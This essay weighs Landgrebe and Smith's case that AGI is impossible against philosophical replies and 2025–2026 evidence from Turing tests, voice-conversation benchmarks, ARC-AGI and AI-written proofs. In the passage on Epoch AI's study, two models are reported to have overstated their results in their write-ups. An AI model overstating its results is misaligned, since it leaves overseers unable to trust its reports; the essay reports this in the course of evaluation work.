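If Landgrebe and Smith's argument were sound, a laboratory could not reach AGI with more data, faster computers or a better design, and investors who paid for AGI itself would be wasting their money. The laboratory might still produce valuable things on the way, since the argument allows for narrow successes such as machine translation. But the laboratory could not use the argument to choose projects, because translation also involves situations that were not in the training data. Their weaker claim, that current mathematics cannot model human intelligence, would give research funders a reason to support new mathematics.

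Renaming the goal would not avoid the argument. A superhuman adaptable intelligence would have to learn to outdo humans at anything they can do, including conversation, so a proof that no machine can converse as people do would rule it out too. The specific goals that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend would mostly be unaffected, because software can find tumours without handling the whole of human life.

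## Whether a machine must model the brain to match it

An argument that nobody can model the human brain shows a limit on machines only if a machine needs such a model to match human abilities. Landgrebe and Smith say in their book that the only way to build AGI is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. If they are wrong about this, the brain could be as hard to model as they claim and AGI could still be possible.

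### Same result, different method

Rapaport distinguishes simulating a behaviour, which means producing the same outputs for the same inputs by any method, from emulating it, which also requires following the same procedure. For example, a person might work out 27 × 14 by adding 270 and 108, while a computer might use binary numbers. Both get 378, so the computer simulates the person's multiplication without emulating it.

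Rapaport thinks AGI requires only simulation. People differ in ability, so a machine only has to perform within the human range, not match a particular brain. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." On this view, Landgrebe and Smith have shown that modelling the brain cannot produce AGI, which does not rule out other methods.

Rapaport also argues that they show, at most, that *perfect* emulation is impossible. Every model leaves out most of the world, and often has to. A hot-air balloonist does not need to know the path of each atom in the balloon and would find the information distracting. People also act on incomplete models, which is why they may respond badly in an emergency or miss a pun.

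In replies to their critics in 2024, Landgrebe and Smith denied ever requiring perfection. They said that nobody knows how to emulate, "at any level of exactness", even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error. Their definition of an adequate model supports the denial, because it allows approximation. But Rapaport quotes passages from their book in which they set a higher standard. In one, they call inexact predictions "insufficient" for an AGI that replaces people in complex tasks in natural environments. In another, they require self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, which no human driver offers. The objection therefore still holds in part, because Landgrebe and Smith sometimes require machines to be more reliable than people, even though they do not require a perfect model of the brain.

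Rapaport asked what turbulence, one of Landgrebe and Smith's main examples of a process that resists modelling, has to do with thinking. They replied that the blood vessels supplying the brain are full of turbulence, and that electric currents spread through the brain in a partly turbulent way. This does not show that a machine must emulate the brain. Blood flow keeps neurons alive, but a computer gets its power in other ways. The currents are more relevant, since they may be part of how the brain processes information. Landgrebe and Smith would still have to show that thinking depends on the turbulent details and that no other process could do the same job.

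### One hurricane and hurricanes in general

Even if a machine must emulate human intelligence, "emulate" can mean two things, as Simon points out in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* A *token* emulation reproduces one particular system, while a *type* emulation produces a new example of the same kind of system. For example, forecasters cannot predict more than a few hours ahead exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but a computer can generate an imaginary hurricane that behaves as hurricanes typically do.

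A system can be unpredictable yet easy to imitate. One example is the rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). A small error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step, on average, so someone who knows that number to within a millionth can predict nothing useful after about 20 steps. Yet almost every starting number produces a sequence that spends half its time below 0.5 and a third of its time below 0.25. A computer that starts from a slightly wrong number therefore soon fails to forecast the original sequence but still produces a typical one.

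Simon accepts, for the sake of argument, that nobody can predict how a particular person will make a hard choice with little information. This would rule out a perfect copy of that person, but AGI requires only a system with human-level intelligence, which might differ from every human. Simon compares such a system to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine. It could not reproduce the tiny variations in human drummers' timing, but musicians still made music with it.

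Landgrebe and Smith replied that a system whose output resembles that of a complex system need not be complex itself. They gave the example of ChatGPT, whose output resembles a person's to some extent but which, they said, is not a complex system. That is true, and sometimes the difference matters, since a simulated hurricane does not make anything wet. But cognitive work consists largely of producing information, and Rapaport points out that a good enough imitation of such work can be the real thing. For example, a program that imitates a translator well produces translations. Even the philosopher John Searle, a leading opponent of the computer theory of mind, thought it obvious that a computer could simulate the brain's operations. Searle (2002) compared this to simulating the weather or the New York stock market.

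Landgrebe and Smith define AGI by how well it copes, not by whether it is a complex system, so they need to show that only complex systems can cope as people do. In their reply, they say that no machine could, for example, look after young children in a playground or silence a heckler with a witty answer. These claims are about performance, so people can test them without first deciding what kind of system the machine is.

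Simon's distinction shows that Landgrebe and Smith cannot infer that AGI is impossible from the fact that individual brains cannot be predicted. It does not show that anyone can build a type emulation of human intelligence. The rule for x is known and its long-run behaviour is stable, whereas nobody knows the corresponding rules for people, who also change as they learn.

### How well people cope

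Simon finds a second argument in Landgrebe and Smith's 2021 paper. According to this argument, people cope with complex systems such as the weather, markets and each other, although nobody can model these systems adequately. A computer could cope with them only by modelling them adequately, so the brain is not a computer.

Simon replies with a dilemma about the word "cope". If it means doing as well as someone with adequate models, people do not cope. Nobody can tell whether it will rain on a particular street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella, and most investors fail to beat the market. If "cope" means getting by with rules of thumb, people do cope, but a machine might manage with rough models too. Engineers can also succeed with approximations. The motion of several bodies under gravity can be chaotic, yet NASA hit an asteroid 160 metres wide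 at a distance of 7 million miles and changed its course.

Landgrebe and Smith replied that the argument was Simon's, not theirs, and agreed that it was flawed. They listed its first premise, that nobody can adequately model some complex systems, among the false ones. This is presumably a slip, since that premise is the central claim of their book. They also said that a flaw in the argument does not prove its conclusion false. They are right, because people might use their rough models in some way that no computer can reproduce.

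But Landgrebe and Smith have to compare machines with how people cope, because that comparison is part of their definition of AGI. If people muddle through, a machine that muddled through equally well would meet the definition. So they cannot rule out AGI just by showing that no machine will ever master complex systems, since people have not mastered them either.

Simon adds that machines with imperfect models might still outdo people at tasks that bring power. Landgrebe and Smith answer that seeking power requires a will. They say chimpanzees have one but computers never can, because nobody can model a will mathematically. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) gives the further reason that every AI application rests on human intentions.

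If machines cannot have a will, that supports the book's title, since a machine with no aims of its own would not set out to rule anyone. But it does little to support the claim that AGI is impossible. A chess program beats people without wanting to win, and people could also give a more general machine its goals. The argument that machines cannot have a will adds no independent support to the argument against AGI, because both infer that no machine can have an ability from the lack of a mathematical model of that ability.

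### What neural networks can represent

In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith answered two theoretical arguments that AGI is possible. One is that, by the universal approximation theorem of 1989, a large enough neural network can represent intelligent behaviour if that behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs.

The theorem is about networks of the form

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b).

Here x is a list of input numbers, and A, b and C contain the network's adjustable numbers. The network applies the function σ separately to each number in its middle layer. In the version that Landgrebe and Smith give, σ can be any continuous function except a polynomial. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error, some network of this form then approximates the function within that margin.

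Suppose σ(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit in the middle layer can then add one bend to a line. With ten units, the network's output can follow straight lines between the points on the curve y = x² at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. These lines are never more than 0.0025 from the curve, and more units would bring them closer.

Landgrebe and Smith point to three restrictions:

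- *Existence only.* The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training on finite data will find it. Someone who knows the formula y = x² can calculate where the bends should go, whereas a program that has only examples must find them by trial and adjustment.
- *Bounded domains.* The ten-unit network is accurate between 0 and 1, but beyond 1 it continues in a straight line. At x = 10 it gives 18.1 instead of 100. Landgrebe and Smith say that natural systems have open, shifting domains.
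- *A stable target.* The theorem assumes that a fixed function exists for the network to approximate. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that one exists for human behaviour.

The restriction to existence is the most serious, because it means we can find out what networks learn only by training them. The restriction to bounded domains matters less than it seems, because new inputs can still fall within the bounds. For example, a digital camera's fixed grid of numbers can hold a picture of something entirely new. A network trained on no similar examples may still handle that picture badly, but the failure would come from its learning rather than from the bounded domain.

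Adding information to the input can sometimes make a changing target stable. "Who is the prime minister?" has no permanent right answer, but it may have one if the input also includes today's news. The same method restored the Markov property in the toy conversation. If the right response changes for reasons the input leaves out, the method fails and the network has to learn again.

Landgrebe and Smith are therefore right that the theorem does not show AGI is possible. Simon still considers it a remarkable achievement, because it gives neural networks a very general set of tools. The restrictions limit what the theorem proves, but they do not show that training must fail.

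### Simulating the physics of a brain

The other theoretical argument relies on physics. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every physical system that could exist with finite resources. This principle, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, is stricter than the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis, which requires only approximation. A Turing machine cannot satisfy it even for classical physics, so Deutsch described a universal quantum computer. An ordinary computer can carry out a quantum computer's calculations, but may need vastly more time.

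Astral Codex Ten's review of the book raised the principle as an objection in 2023. Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument in three steps:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws determine how it changes. In quantum mechanics, the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) turns the state of an isolated system at the start into its state after time t. H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy, including the interactions of its parts, and ħ is a constant of nature.
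3. By the principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change, so nothing rules out simulating a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith answer, correctly, that the principle is a conjecture. They also say that nobody could obtain H or the starting state for the roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles of a brain, or for the surroundings with which it constantly exchanges energy and information. Writing down the joint quantum state of just 300 particles, each with two basic states, generally takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

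This is a good reason to think that nobody will copy a particular brain particle by particle, but it does not show that intelligence depends on such a copy. No two people's brains have ever been in the same physical state, yet almost everyone learns to talk. A vast range of starting states must therefore produce intelligence, and an engineer would need to find only one of them, or a simpler system with the same abilities. A child's brain also grows without anyone specifying its particles. Human DNA contains only about 750 megabytes of information, although it needs a living cell and suitable surroundings to have its effect. Engineers could therefore conceivably start without measuring a brain, although none of this explains how to build one.

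Landgrebe and Smith's remaining answer is that an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment. This is a sound objection to using a simulated brain to forecast the future, but a person also lives through only one course of events and cannot predict the world. If a simulated person could answer new questions as well as a real one, it would be intelligent by the ordinary standard.

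Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they accept that a complex system's behaviour is computable once someone has the right model. This concession is important because the book compares the impossibility of AGI to the halting problem, for which no correct program exists. On their present view, a program that behaves like a brain may exist, but nobody can find it.

### Building what nobody can predict

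The claim that nobody can find such a program depends on a premise that Landgrebe and Smith stated in 2024, that engineers can make an artefact that meets given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. If the premise is false, engineers might produce an intelligent machine before they have a model of intelligence.

Trained neural networks are counterexamples if the argument requires engineers to have the model in advance. GPT-2's developers wrote its training procedure, but they had to test the trained network to learn how well it resolved ambiguous sentences. Landgrebe himself has compared the design of AlphaFold to alchemy, because its makers tried different data and network designs until something worked. He also called the result an achievement "at the very apex of human culture".

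Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the finished network is itself a mathematical model, and that anyone can predict its answers by running it. But then engineers could train an intelligent program before they had the required model, because the finished program would count as that model.

Elsewhere in the 2024 replies, Landgrebe and Smith relax the premise themselves. They say that a machine needs a testing scheme, but not necessarily a mathematical one. Their example is tyres, since they say no mathematical model of braking with friction exists. Manufacturers still make tyres that stop cars. If testing is enough for tyres, Landgrebe and Smith need a further reason why it could never be enough for an intelligent machine.

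In a 2022 review of Landgrebe and Smith's book, the AI researcher Walid Saba makes a similar objection. Saba cites a remark by John McCarthy, a founder of AI, that people can build systems they cannot understand. A program in the language LISP, for example, can rewrite itself while it runs. Saba says that nobody can model such programs mathematically. This claim is too strong, because the code and the rules of the language determine each step exactly. Programmers have no general method of predicting where the steps will lead, but they can run the program without one.

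Schulz and Hastings, in *What is a machine?*, agree with Landgrebe and Smith that nobody can engineer an emulation of the brain, but they think intelligence might arise from artefacts in another way. They tell a deliberately improbable story in which an ancient civilisation, itself made of inorganic matter, manufactured simple microbes, some of which reached Earth and evolved into people. Humans would then descend from machines whose makers neither intended nor predicted human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith would say that evolving things are not machines, since they define machines as logic systems that people plan for a purpose. Schulz and Hastings conclude that an unpredictable intelligent artefact might still exist, even if it isn't a "machine" by this definition.

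Landgrebe and Smith answer that nobody can create artefacts that evolve, because engineers design every machine with a fixed set of possible states. But a machine with a fixed set of states can still change a great deal. A network's adjustable numbers can take only finitely many values in a computer's memory, yet training can make the same network translate text or play chess.

Engineers who rely on testing instead of a predictive model know how a machine behaved in the tests, but may not know how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer suggests that Landgrebe and Smith's arguments therefore count less against AI itself than against formal guarantees of its safety.

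### Brains as finite learners

Landgrebe and Smith's statistical argument about distribution shift is not specific to computers. People also learn from a finite past and face the same changing future, so if the argument proved that no such learner could cope with the change, it would prove the same of people.

Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a relevant difference between brains and machines. They use the philosopher Max Scheler's definition of intelligence, by which an animal behaves intelligently when it responds suddenly and suitably, without trial and error, to a situation new to both it and its species. But they attribute such behaviour to billions of years of evolution, so even on their account no brain meets a new situation entirely unprepared.

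Landgrebe and Smith sometimes suggest that brains succeed because they are complex systems. Simon replies that complexity alone does not help a system to survive, as the short life of a hurricane shows. A brain also has to control its complexity, and computation is one way it might do so. Landgrebe and Smith also mention people's direct access to the world through perception. This access may explain some of people's flexibility, but cameras and other sensors also give machines information about their surroundings, and it is unclear what further access intelligence requires.

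Brains keep learning throughout life, whereas many neural networks stop adjusting their weights when training ends. This limit comes from the design of those networks and doesn't apply to computers in general. Suppose a quantity changes by at most 1 each day but can eventually reach any level. A program that always predicts the first day's value could be wrong by 1,000 after 1,000 days. A program that predicts the previous day's value is never wrong by more than 1, even if the quantity has long since left the range of its early values.

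The second program works because the daily changes have a limit, even though the level does not. If the changes had no pattern, neither a brain nor a machine could learn to prepare for them. Landgrebe and Smith believe that brains can manage with less regularity than any machine needs. But they also say that nobody understands how even a parrot does this, and without that understanding, nobody can show that a machine could not do the same.

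## What conversational AI and tests of novelty have shown

Anyone can check some of the critics' claims by watching how machines behave. Landgrebe and Smith made several such claims in 2019, alongside their argument that no model can capture dialogue:

- Most people would "rapidly sense" that they were talking to a machine.
- Chatbots would go on giving bland replies and losing the thread of long conversations, because the methods of the time could not cure either fault.
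- No model could work out what an interrupted remark means, what people mean when they talk over each other, or how to respond to a pause.
- Machines would fail as soon as gestures, facial expressions or tone of voice affected what someone meant.

They did expect chatbots to handle routine requests, such as booking a haircut. Since then, machines have come much closer to human conversation in text than in speech.

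### A Turing test with two partners

In the best-known version of Turing's test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with two groups, students at UC San Diego and paid online participants. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Each interrogator chatted with both partners at once for five minutes, knowing that exactly one was human. If interrogators guessed at random, they would mistake the machine for the human half the time.

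Jones and Bergen gave some of the models a "persona" prompt, with instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows hand-written rules and often turns a person's statement into a question. The table shows how often interrogators chose each system as the human.

| System | With persona | Without persona |
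|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 23% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person. They chose LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports that three suitably prompted systems were chosen at least 50% of the time. This contradicts the prediction that most people would quickly notice the machine, at least for short typed conversations.

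ELIZA's score shows that many interrogators found the task hard. If everyone who recognised ELIZA chose correctly and everyone else guessed at random, 46% of the interrogators were guessing. A program that deceives such interrogators for five minutes may still converse badly by stricter standards.

Winning 73% of the time also does not make GPT-4.5 indistinguishable from a person. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) measures how well judges can tell two speakers apart as |2a − 1|, where a is the share of correct choices. The result is 0 for guessing and 1 for judges who are always right or always wrong. Interrogators were right about GPT-4.5 27% of the time, which gives 0.46, and about ELIZA 77% of the time, which gives 0.54. By this measure, they could tell GPT-4.5 from a person almost as well as they could ELIZA, but with GPT-4.5 they usually mistook the person for the machine.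 LLaMa-3.1, at 0.12, came much closer to being indistinguishable.

### What the persona contributed

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen thinks the models won by making humanlike mistakes, not by displaying knowledge. He also thinks they can appear human but are less able to work out how on their own.

People did part of the work by writing the prompt, which supplied a character and a style but no replies to particular questions. Landgrebe and Smith thought this kind of cover story could never be enough, because a person may bring up anything they have experienced, read about or imagined, but it was enough for a five-minute conversation.

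The need for a persona matters less for AGI than for the Turing test. A machine can be easy to talk to without pretending to be human, and none of Landgrebe and Smith's four criteria for a conversing machine requires deception. GPT-4o scored two percentage points below ELIZA on the Turing test, although it could do far more. Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system seems rather than how intelligent it is.

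### Longer conversations and more experienced judges

Five minutes may be too short to expose a machine, but UC San Diego reports that models also passed in a separate experiment Jones and Bergen ran with 15-minute conversations. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell real group discussions from ones that language models had generated. The length of a discussion had no significant effect on their success (p = 0.36). This is weak evidence that length makes no difference, since an experiment can miss a real effect, and people reading a finished discussion cannot ask their own questions.

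Some judges are better than others at identifying machines. The San Diego students did slightly better than the online participants, possibly because they could ask about campus life. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) used recorded speech and found that the participants most familiar with AI identified speakers correctly 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Younger participants also did better, but gender and education made little difference. None of these tests used trained interrogators who could question a machine for hours, so they don't show how long a machine could deceive an expert.

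A test's duration can also mean either the number of exchanges or the time they span. Brunet points out that ten exchanges over six months would test different abilities from ten thousand in a week. A week of constant talk might expose contradictions. A judge who returned over six months might notice that nothing had happened to the machine in the meantime. A spouse knows how one particular person changes, but a stranger who chats for a few minutes can judge only whether a conversation partner seems like *some* person.

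### Conversation without special effort

Landgrebe and Smith's most demanding criterion is that a conversation must take no special effort, whatever its aim or length. The Turing test doesn't measure this directly, because the interrogator's only aim is to identify the machine. A better test is whether a system keeps track of what its partner has said.

*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in spoken conversations of 22 to 24 turns about everyday tasks, such as planning a road trip. At certain points, the user asked a question whose right answer depended on the conversation so far. For example, one user asked which store to go to without having named one, so the correct reply was that the user had not named a store. Other questions rested on a false accusation or made no sense.

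The study compared three systems that companies run on their own servers, three open models that anyone can download, and a "cascade", which transcribes speech, passes the text to a language model and reads the reply aloud. Google's Gemini Live answered 88% of the 52 questions acceptably, OpenAI's GPT-Live 85%, the cascade 75% and OpenAI's older GPT-Realtime 67%. The open models scored between 14% and 35%. The most common failures were treating nonsense as a sensible question, not replying at all, and inventing information. GPT-Realtime did not reply in 10 of its 17 failures, so its score partly reflects trouble with taking turns as well as remembering.

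Each conversation contained about five of these questions. If failures are independent, a system with an 88% success rate has a 0.88⁵, or about 53%, chance of getting all five right, so someone relying on the answers would need to check them. However, He and colleagues chose the questions to catch systems out and did not test people on them, and people also forget what others have told them. A model from the same family as Gemini Live wrote the conversations and graded the answers, which is a reason to be cautious about Gemini Live's small lead.

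These results do not fit the view that chatbots soon lose track of a conversation. The grading model gave the conversations with GPT-Live and Gemini Live average coherence scores of 82 and 86 out of 100. Li and colleagues likewise found that systems came close to people in remembering earlier remarks and moving logically from one turn to the next, although the dialogues lasted only 20 to 60 seconds.

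Landgrebe and Smith also thought that chatbots' faults would prevent "any sane user" from forming a long-term relationship with one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT using features such as voice and dictation, and that the company is monitoring users for emotional reliance. The monitoring shows that OpenAI takes the possibility of attachment seriously, but not how many attachments people form.

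Machines therefore partly meet this criterion. Many people can talk to them about many subjects with little trouble but still have to watch for errors, and a 24-turn conversation falls far short of arbitrary length.

### Taking the initiative

Landgrebe and Smith also require a machine to take part in conversation as a person would, not only to answer when spoken to. Older voice assistants could hardly do this, because they waited for silence before replying. Full-duplex systems listen while they speak. According to OpenAI, GPT-Live decides many times per second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool.

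A model that can interrupt may still do so at the wrong moment. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 full-duplex models on eight conversational actions, using 4,691 short test cases. More than half of the cases came from recordings of real conversations, including meetings and customer service calls. The table gives some results for the four commercial models in the study, which did not test GPT-Live. Each figure shows how often the model performed the action when it should have.

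| Model | Stops when interrupted | Speaks again after an interruption | Takes its turn on time | Gives a brief "mhm" | Interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 100% | 97.0% | 38.3% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 100% | 77.7% | 27.5% | 0.2% | 8.8% |
| Grok Voice | 100% | 80.5% | 30.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 100% | 91.3% | 41.3% | 3.8% | 2.2% |

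These models reliably let the user speak but hardly ever interrupt, even when safety requires it. The open model Moshi interrupted in 67.5% of the cases where it should have, but what it said never served the purpose of the interruption.

InteractionBench seems to support the same conclusion. Its ten grammar tasks require a system to correct a speaker's mistake while the speaker is still talking, and none of the seven systems passed any of them. The correction has to start within 50 to 300 milliseconds of the wrong word. Few people could respond that quickly, but allowing the systems one second did not improve the results. GPT-Live did better at showing that it was listening. It gave a brief acknowledgement, without taking over, in 60% of long user turns, compared with 10% for GPT-Realtime. It also made unwanted interjections, such as telling a user who had only paused, "You don't need a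 comma."

Some of this may reflect training more than a limit on what machines can do. Dong and colleagues found that models tended to do well at the actions their developers had trained them for. Raon-SpeechChat, whose developers had trained it to make brief acknowledgements, gave them in 31% of the appropriate cases, while most other models hardly ever did. Developers may also prefer assistants that don't interrupt customers.

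Current voice systems mostly fail this criterion. The two benchmarks also test only small, immediate kinds of initiative. They don't cover the kind a person shows by steering a conversation towards a subject for half an hour, or by bringing up something that has worried them since last week.

### Speaking and listening

The third criterion is that the conversation must be spoken. Li and colleagues recorded 28 people talking to nine voice systems, all from 2025 or earlier, and asked 397 participants in an online game whether the second speaker was human. Participants judged the systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese.

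The test favoured the machines in some ways. Li and colleagues removed dialogues in which a system revealed that it was a machine, evened out the pauses, and left out many human conversations with interruptions, which the systems could not yet imitate. They also included scripted dialogues read by speech software. These seemed more human than most of the voice systems' dialogues but less human than those between real people, so the sound of the voice explains only part of the gap.

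Raters scored the dialogues on 18 aspects of human-likeness. The systems did well on meaning but badly on rhythm and emphasis, emotional expression, and small signs of a human speaker such as breathing and "um". Their characters also seemed mechanical. Landgrebe and Smith had mostly emphasized the difficulty of interpreting what people say, but in these short dialogues the systems were recognizable as machines by how they spoke.

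GPT-Live is newer than these systems. OpenAI says that people strongly preferred it to the company's previous voice mode in conversations of five to ten minutes. That comparison shows progress between products, but not how close GPT-Live comes to a human speaker.

Machines now handle simple interruptions, contrary to the 2019 prediction. When a user cut in with an unrelated request, GPT-Live, GPT-Realtime and Gemini Live stopped and dealt with the new request in at least 90% of InteractionBench's cases. In DuplexAct, the commercial models that spoke again after an interruption adapted what they said appropriately 79% to 90% of the time.

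The models are much worse at adjusting a reply while they are giving it. Landgrebe and Smith stress that speakers constantly do this in response to their listeners' reactions. Dong and colleagues tested cases in which the listener's reaction called for a shorter or simpler explanation. On average, the models rightly kept talking in more than 85% of these cases, but when they did, they shortened or simplified their reply only about 5% of the time.

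Conversational AI also has difficulty with pauses. In InteractionBench, a user stopped for a second and a half in the middle of a sentence. GPT-Live appeared to wait in 23 of 30 cases, but its server's clock showed that it had begun to speak during 28 of the 30 pauses. A network delay of about a second and a half had hidden most of this from the user. With the delay removed, its overall score for timing fell from 86% to 56%. Speaking early is not always a fault, since He and colleagues cite a finding that people typically begin about 150 milliseconds before the other speaker finishes. But these tests measure only whether a system waits, not whether it can tell a thoughtful pause from an angry one, which Landgrebe and Smith thought no machine could do.

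Machines therefore partly meet the speech criterion. They can hold a useful spoken conversation, but no evidence so far suggests that they speak and listen as people do.

### Seeing the other person

The remaining criterion requires the machine to see its partner and respond to gestures and facial expressions. GPT-Live could not use video when OpenAI launched it in July 2026, although older versions of ChatGPT's voice feature could. The Turing tests described above used text or sound alone, and neither InteractionBench nor DuplexAct scores responses to faces or gestures.

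The closest evidence concerns tone of voice. InteractionBench includes shouted requests and whispered ones, such as asking for a reminder while a baby is asleep. GPT-Live replied suitably to nine out of ten, but the words often made the situation clear, so it may not have used the tone at all. Across all seven systems, only 2 of 35 replies to whispered requests were quieter than the system's normal speech. When users asked for a whisper, Gemini Live whispered in eight cases out of ten, and no other system did so in more than two. But Gemini Live lowered its voice without being asked for only one of the five whispered requests, so an inability to whisper is only part of the problem.

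This criterion is effectively untested. Since general intelligence does not require sight, a failure would in any case say little about AGI.

### Puzzles and games with unknown rules

Conversation follows many familiar patterns, so a machine might do well at it through enormous experience and still fail at anything new. Landgrebe and Smith expect tests to confirm their October 2026 prediction about unfamiliar token sequences, as long as testers keep renewing the material and keep it out of the training data.

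They think *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues, already makes such failures obvious. In that study, the accuracy of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, collapsed on puzzles above a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, would complete all 1,023 correctly only about 36% of the time. The standard solution appears in many textbooks, so failure on a large tower may come from the task's length rather than its novelty.

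Chollet's ARC-AGI tests aim at novelty more directly. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the same test in November 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to try actions, see what they change, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. For instance, a player might find that one key moves a block and that touching a coloured square changes the block's shape, and only later discover that the block has to match a pattern elsewhere on the screen. The score also reflects efficiency, so a system cannot do well by trying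 everything. At launch, people could solve all the games, while the best AI models scored under 1%.

Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup, the software that connects a model to the games, and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reports these results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup. The setup can affect the score by, for example, determining how the model keeps track of earlier moves, so the standard results are the fairer comparison between the two models. The 100% shows what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with suitable support.

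Scores this high are hard to reconcile with the prediction that machines cannot cope with unfamiliar sequences. But developers had eight months to learn what kind of game to expect and could have trained their models on similar games. The models that succeeded in November faced a more familiar challenge than those that scored under 1% in March. Human players also had experience of other games, so the test never compared complete beginners.

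The result is weaker evidence about open-ended situations. Finding out what an object does by trying it resembles the problem Roli and colleagues gave their robot, which had to discover that an engine block can crack a coconut. But a game has few actions and fixed rules, so Landgrebe and Smith would call it a logic system. Success in a game refutes their broad claim about unfamiliar sequences but does not test their narrower claim about environments whose rules keep changing.

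### Proofs that nobody had written

A proof of an open problem is new in a stronger sense than an unfamiliar game, because no training text can contain a proof that nobody has found. Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that in November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. In the same month, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed.

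VP ≠ VNP concerns two quantities with similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each formula has about 2.4 billion billion products, and the determinant subtracts some of them. A standard shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. The theorem implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

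The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are also written for Lean, a proof checker, so their success does not depend on a judge's impression. They show that a machine can produce a long, correct and original sequence of steps. Even if the proofs use only known techniques, specialists had failed for decades to find the right combination.

This is easier to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 paper than with their 2026 prediction. The paper accepts that machines can outdo people where a computer can score the results automatically, as in Go, and a proof checker does this for mathematics. The rules of mathematics also stay fixed, unlike those of the human world. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that machines can go beyond their training data, but weak evidence that they can do so where nobody can define success exactly.

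### A training method that two models failed to invent

AI research provides a less favourable example. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models had thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether models can invent one.

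The models could measure how much each idea helped, so the lack of an automatic score does not explain this failure. One possible explanation is that a computer can check an attempted proof quickly and with little computation, whereas each test of a training method takes a good deal of computing. A researcher therefore needs to guess well which training ideas are worth trying, and the models may lack this judgement.

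The study shows that at least two capable models fell far short of the best recent human work on one new problem. It does not show how an individual researcher would have done with the same budget. Many people work on training methods, and Epoch AI chose one that had succeeded, so most researchers might also have failed to match it. Models of the same period could find original proofs, so the evidence fits better with an ability that varies by kind of problem than with a general inability to handle new problems.

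### Imitation and understanding

A critic can accept all the successes and still deny that they show understanding. The best-known argument for this is Searle's "Chinese room", from 1980. Searle imagines someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rule book to answer Chinese messages. The answers seem fluent to people outside, but the person understands none of them. Searle concludes that a computer could follow its program and converse perfectly without understanding anything.

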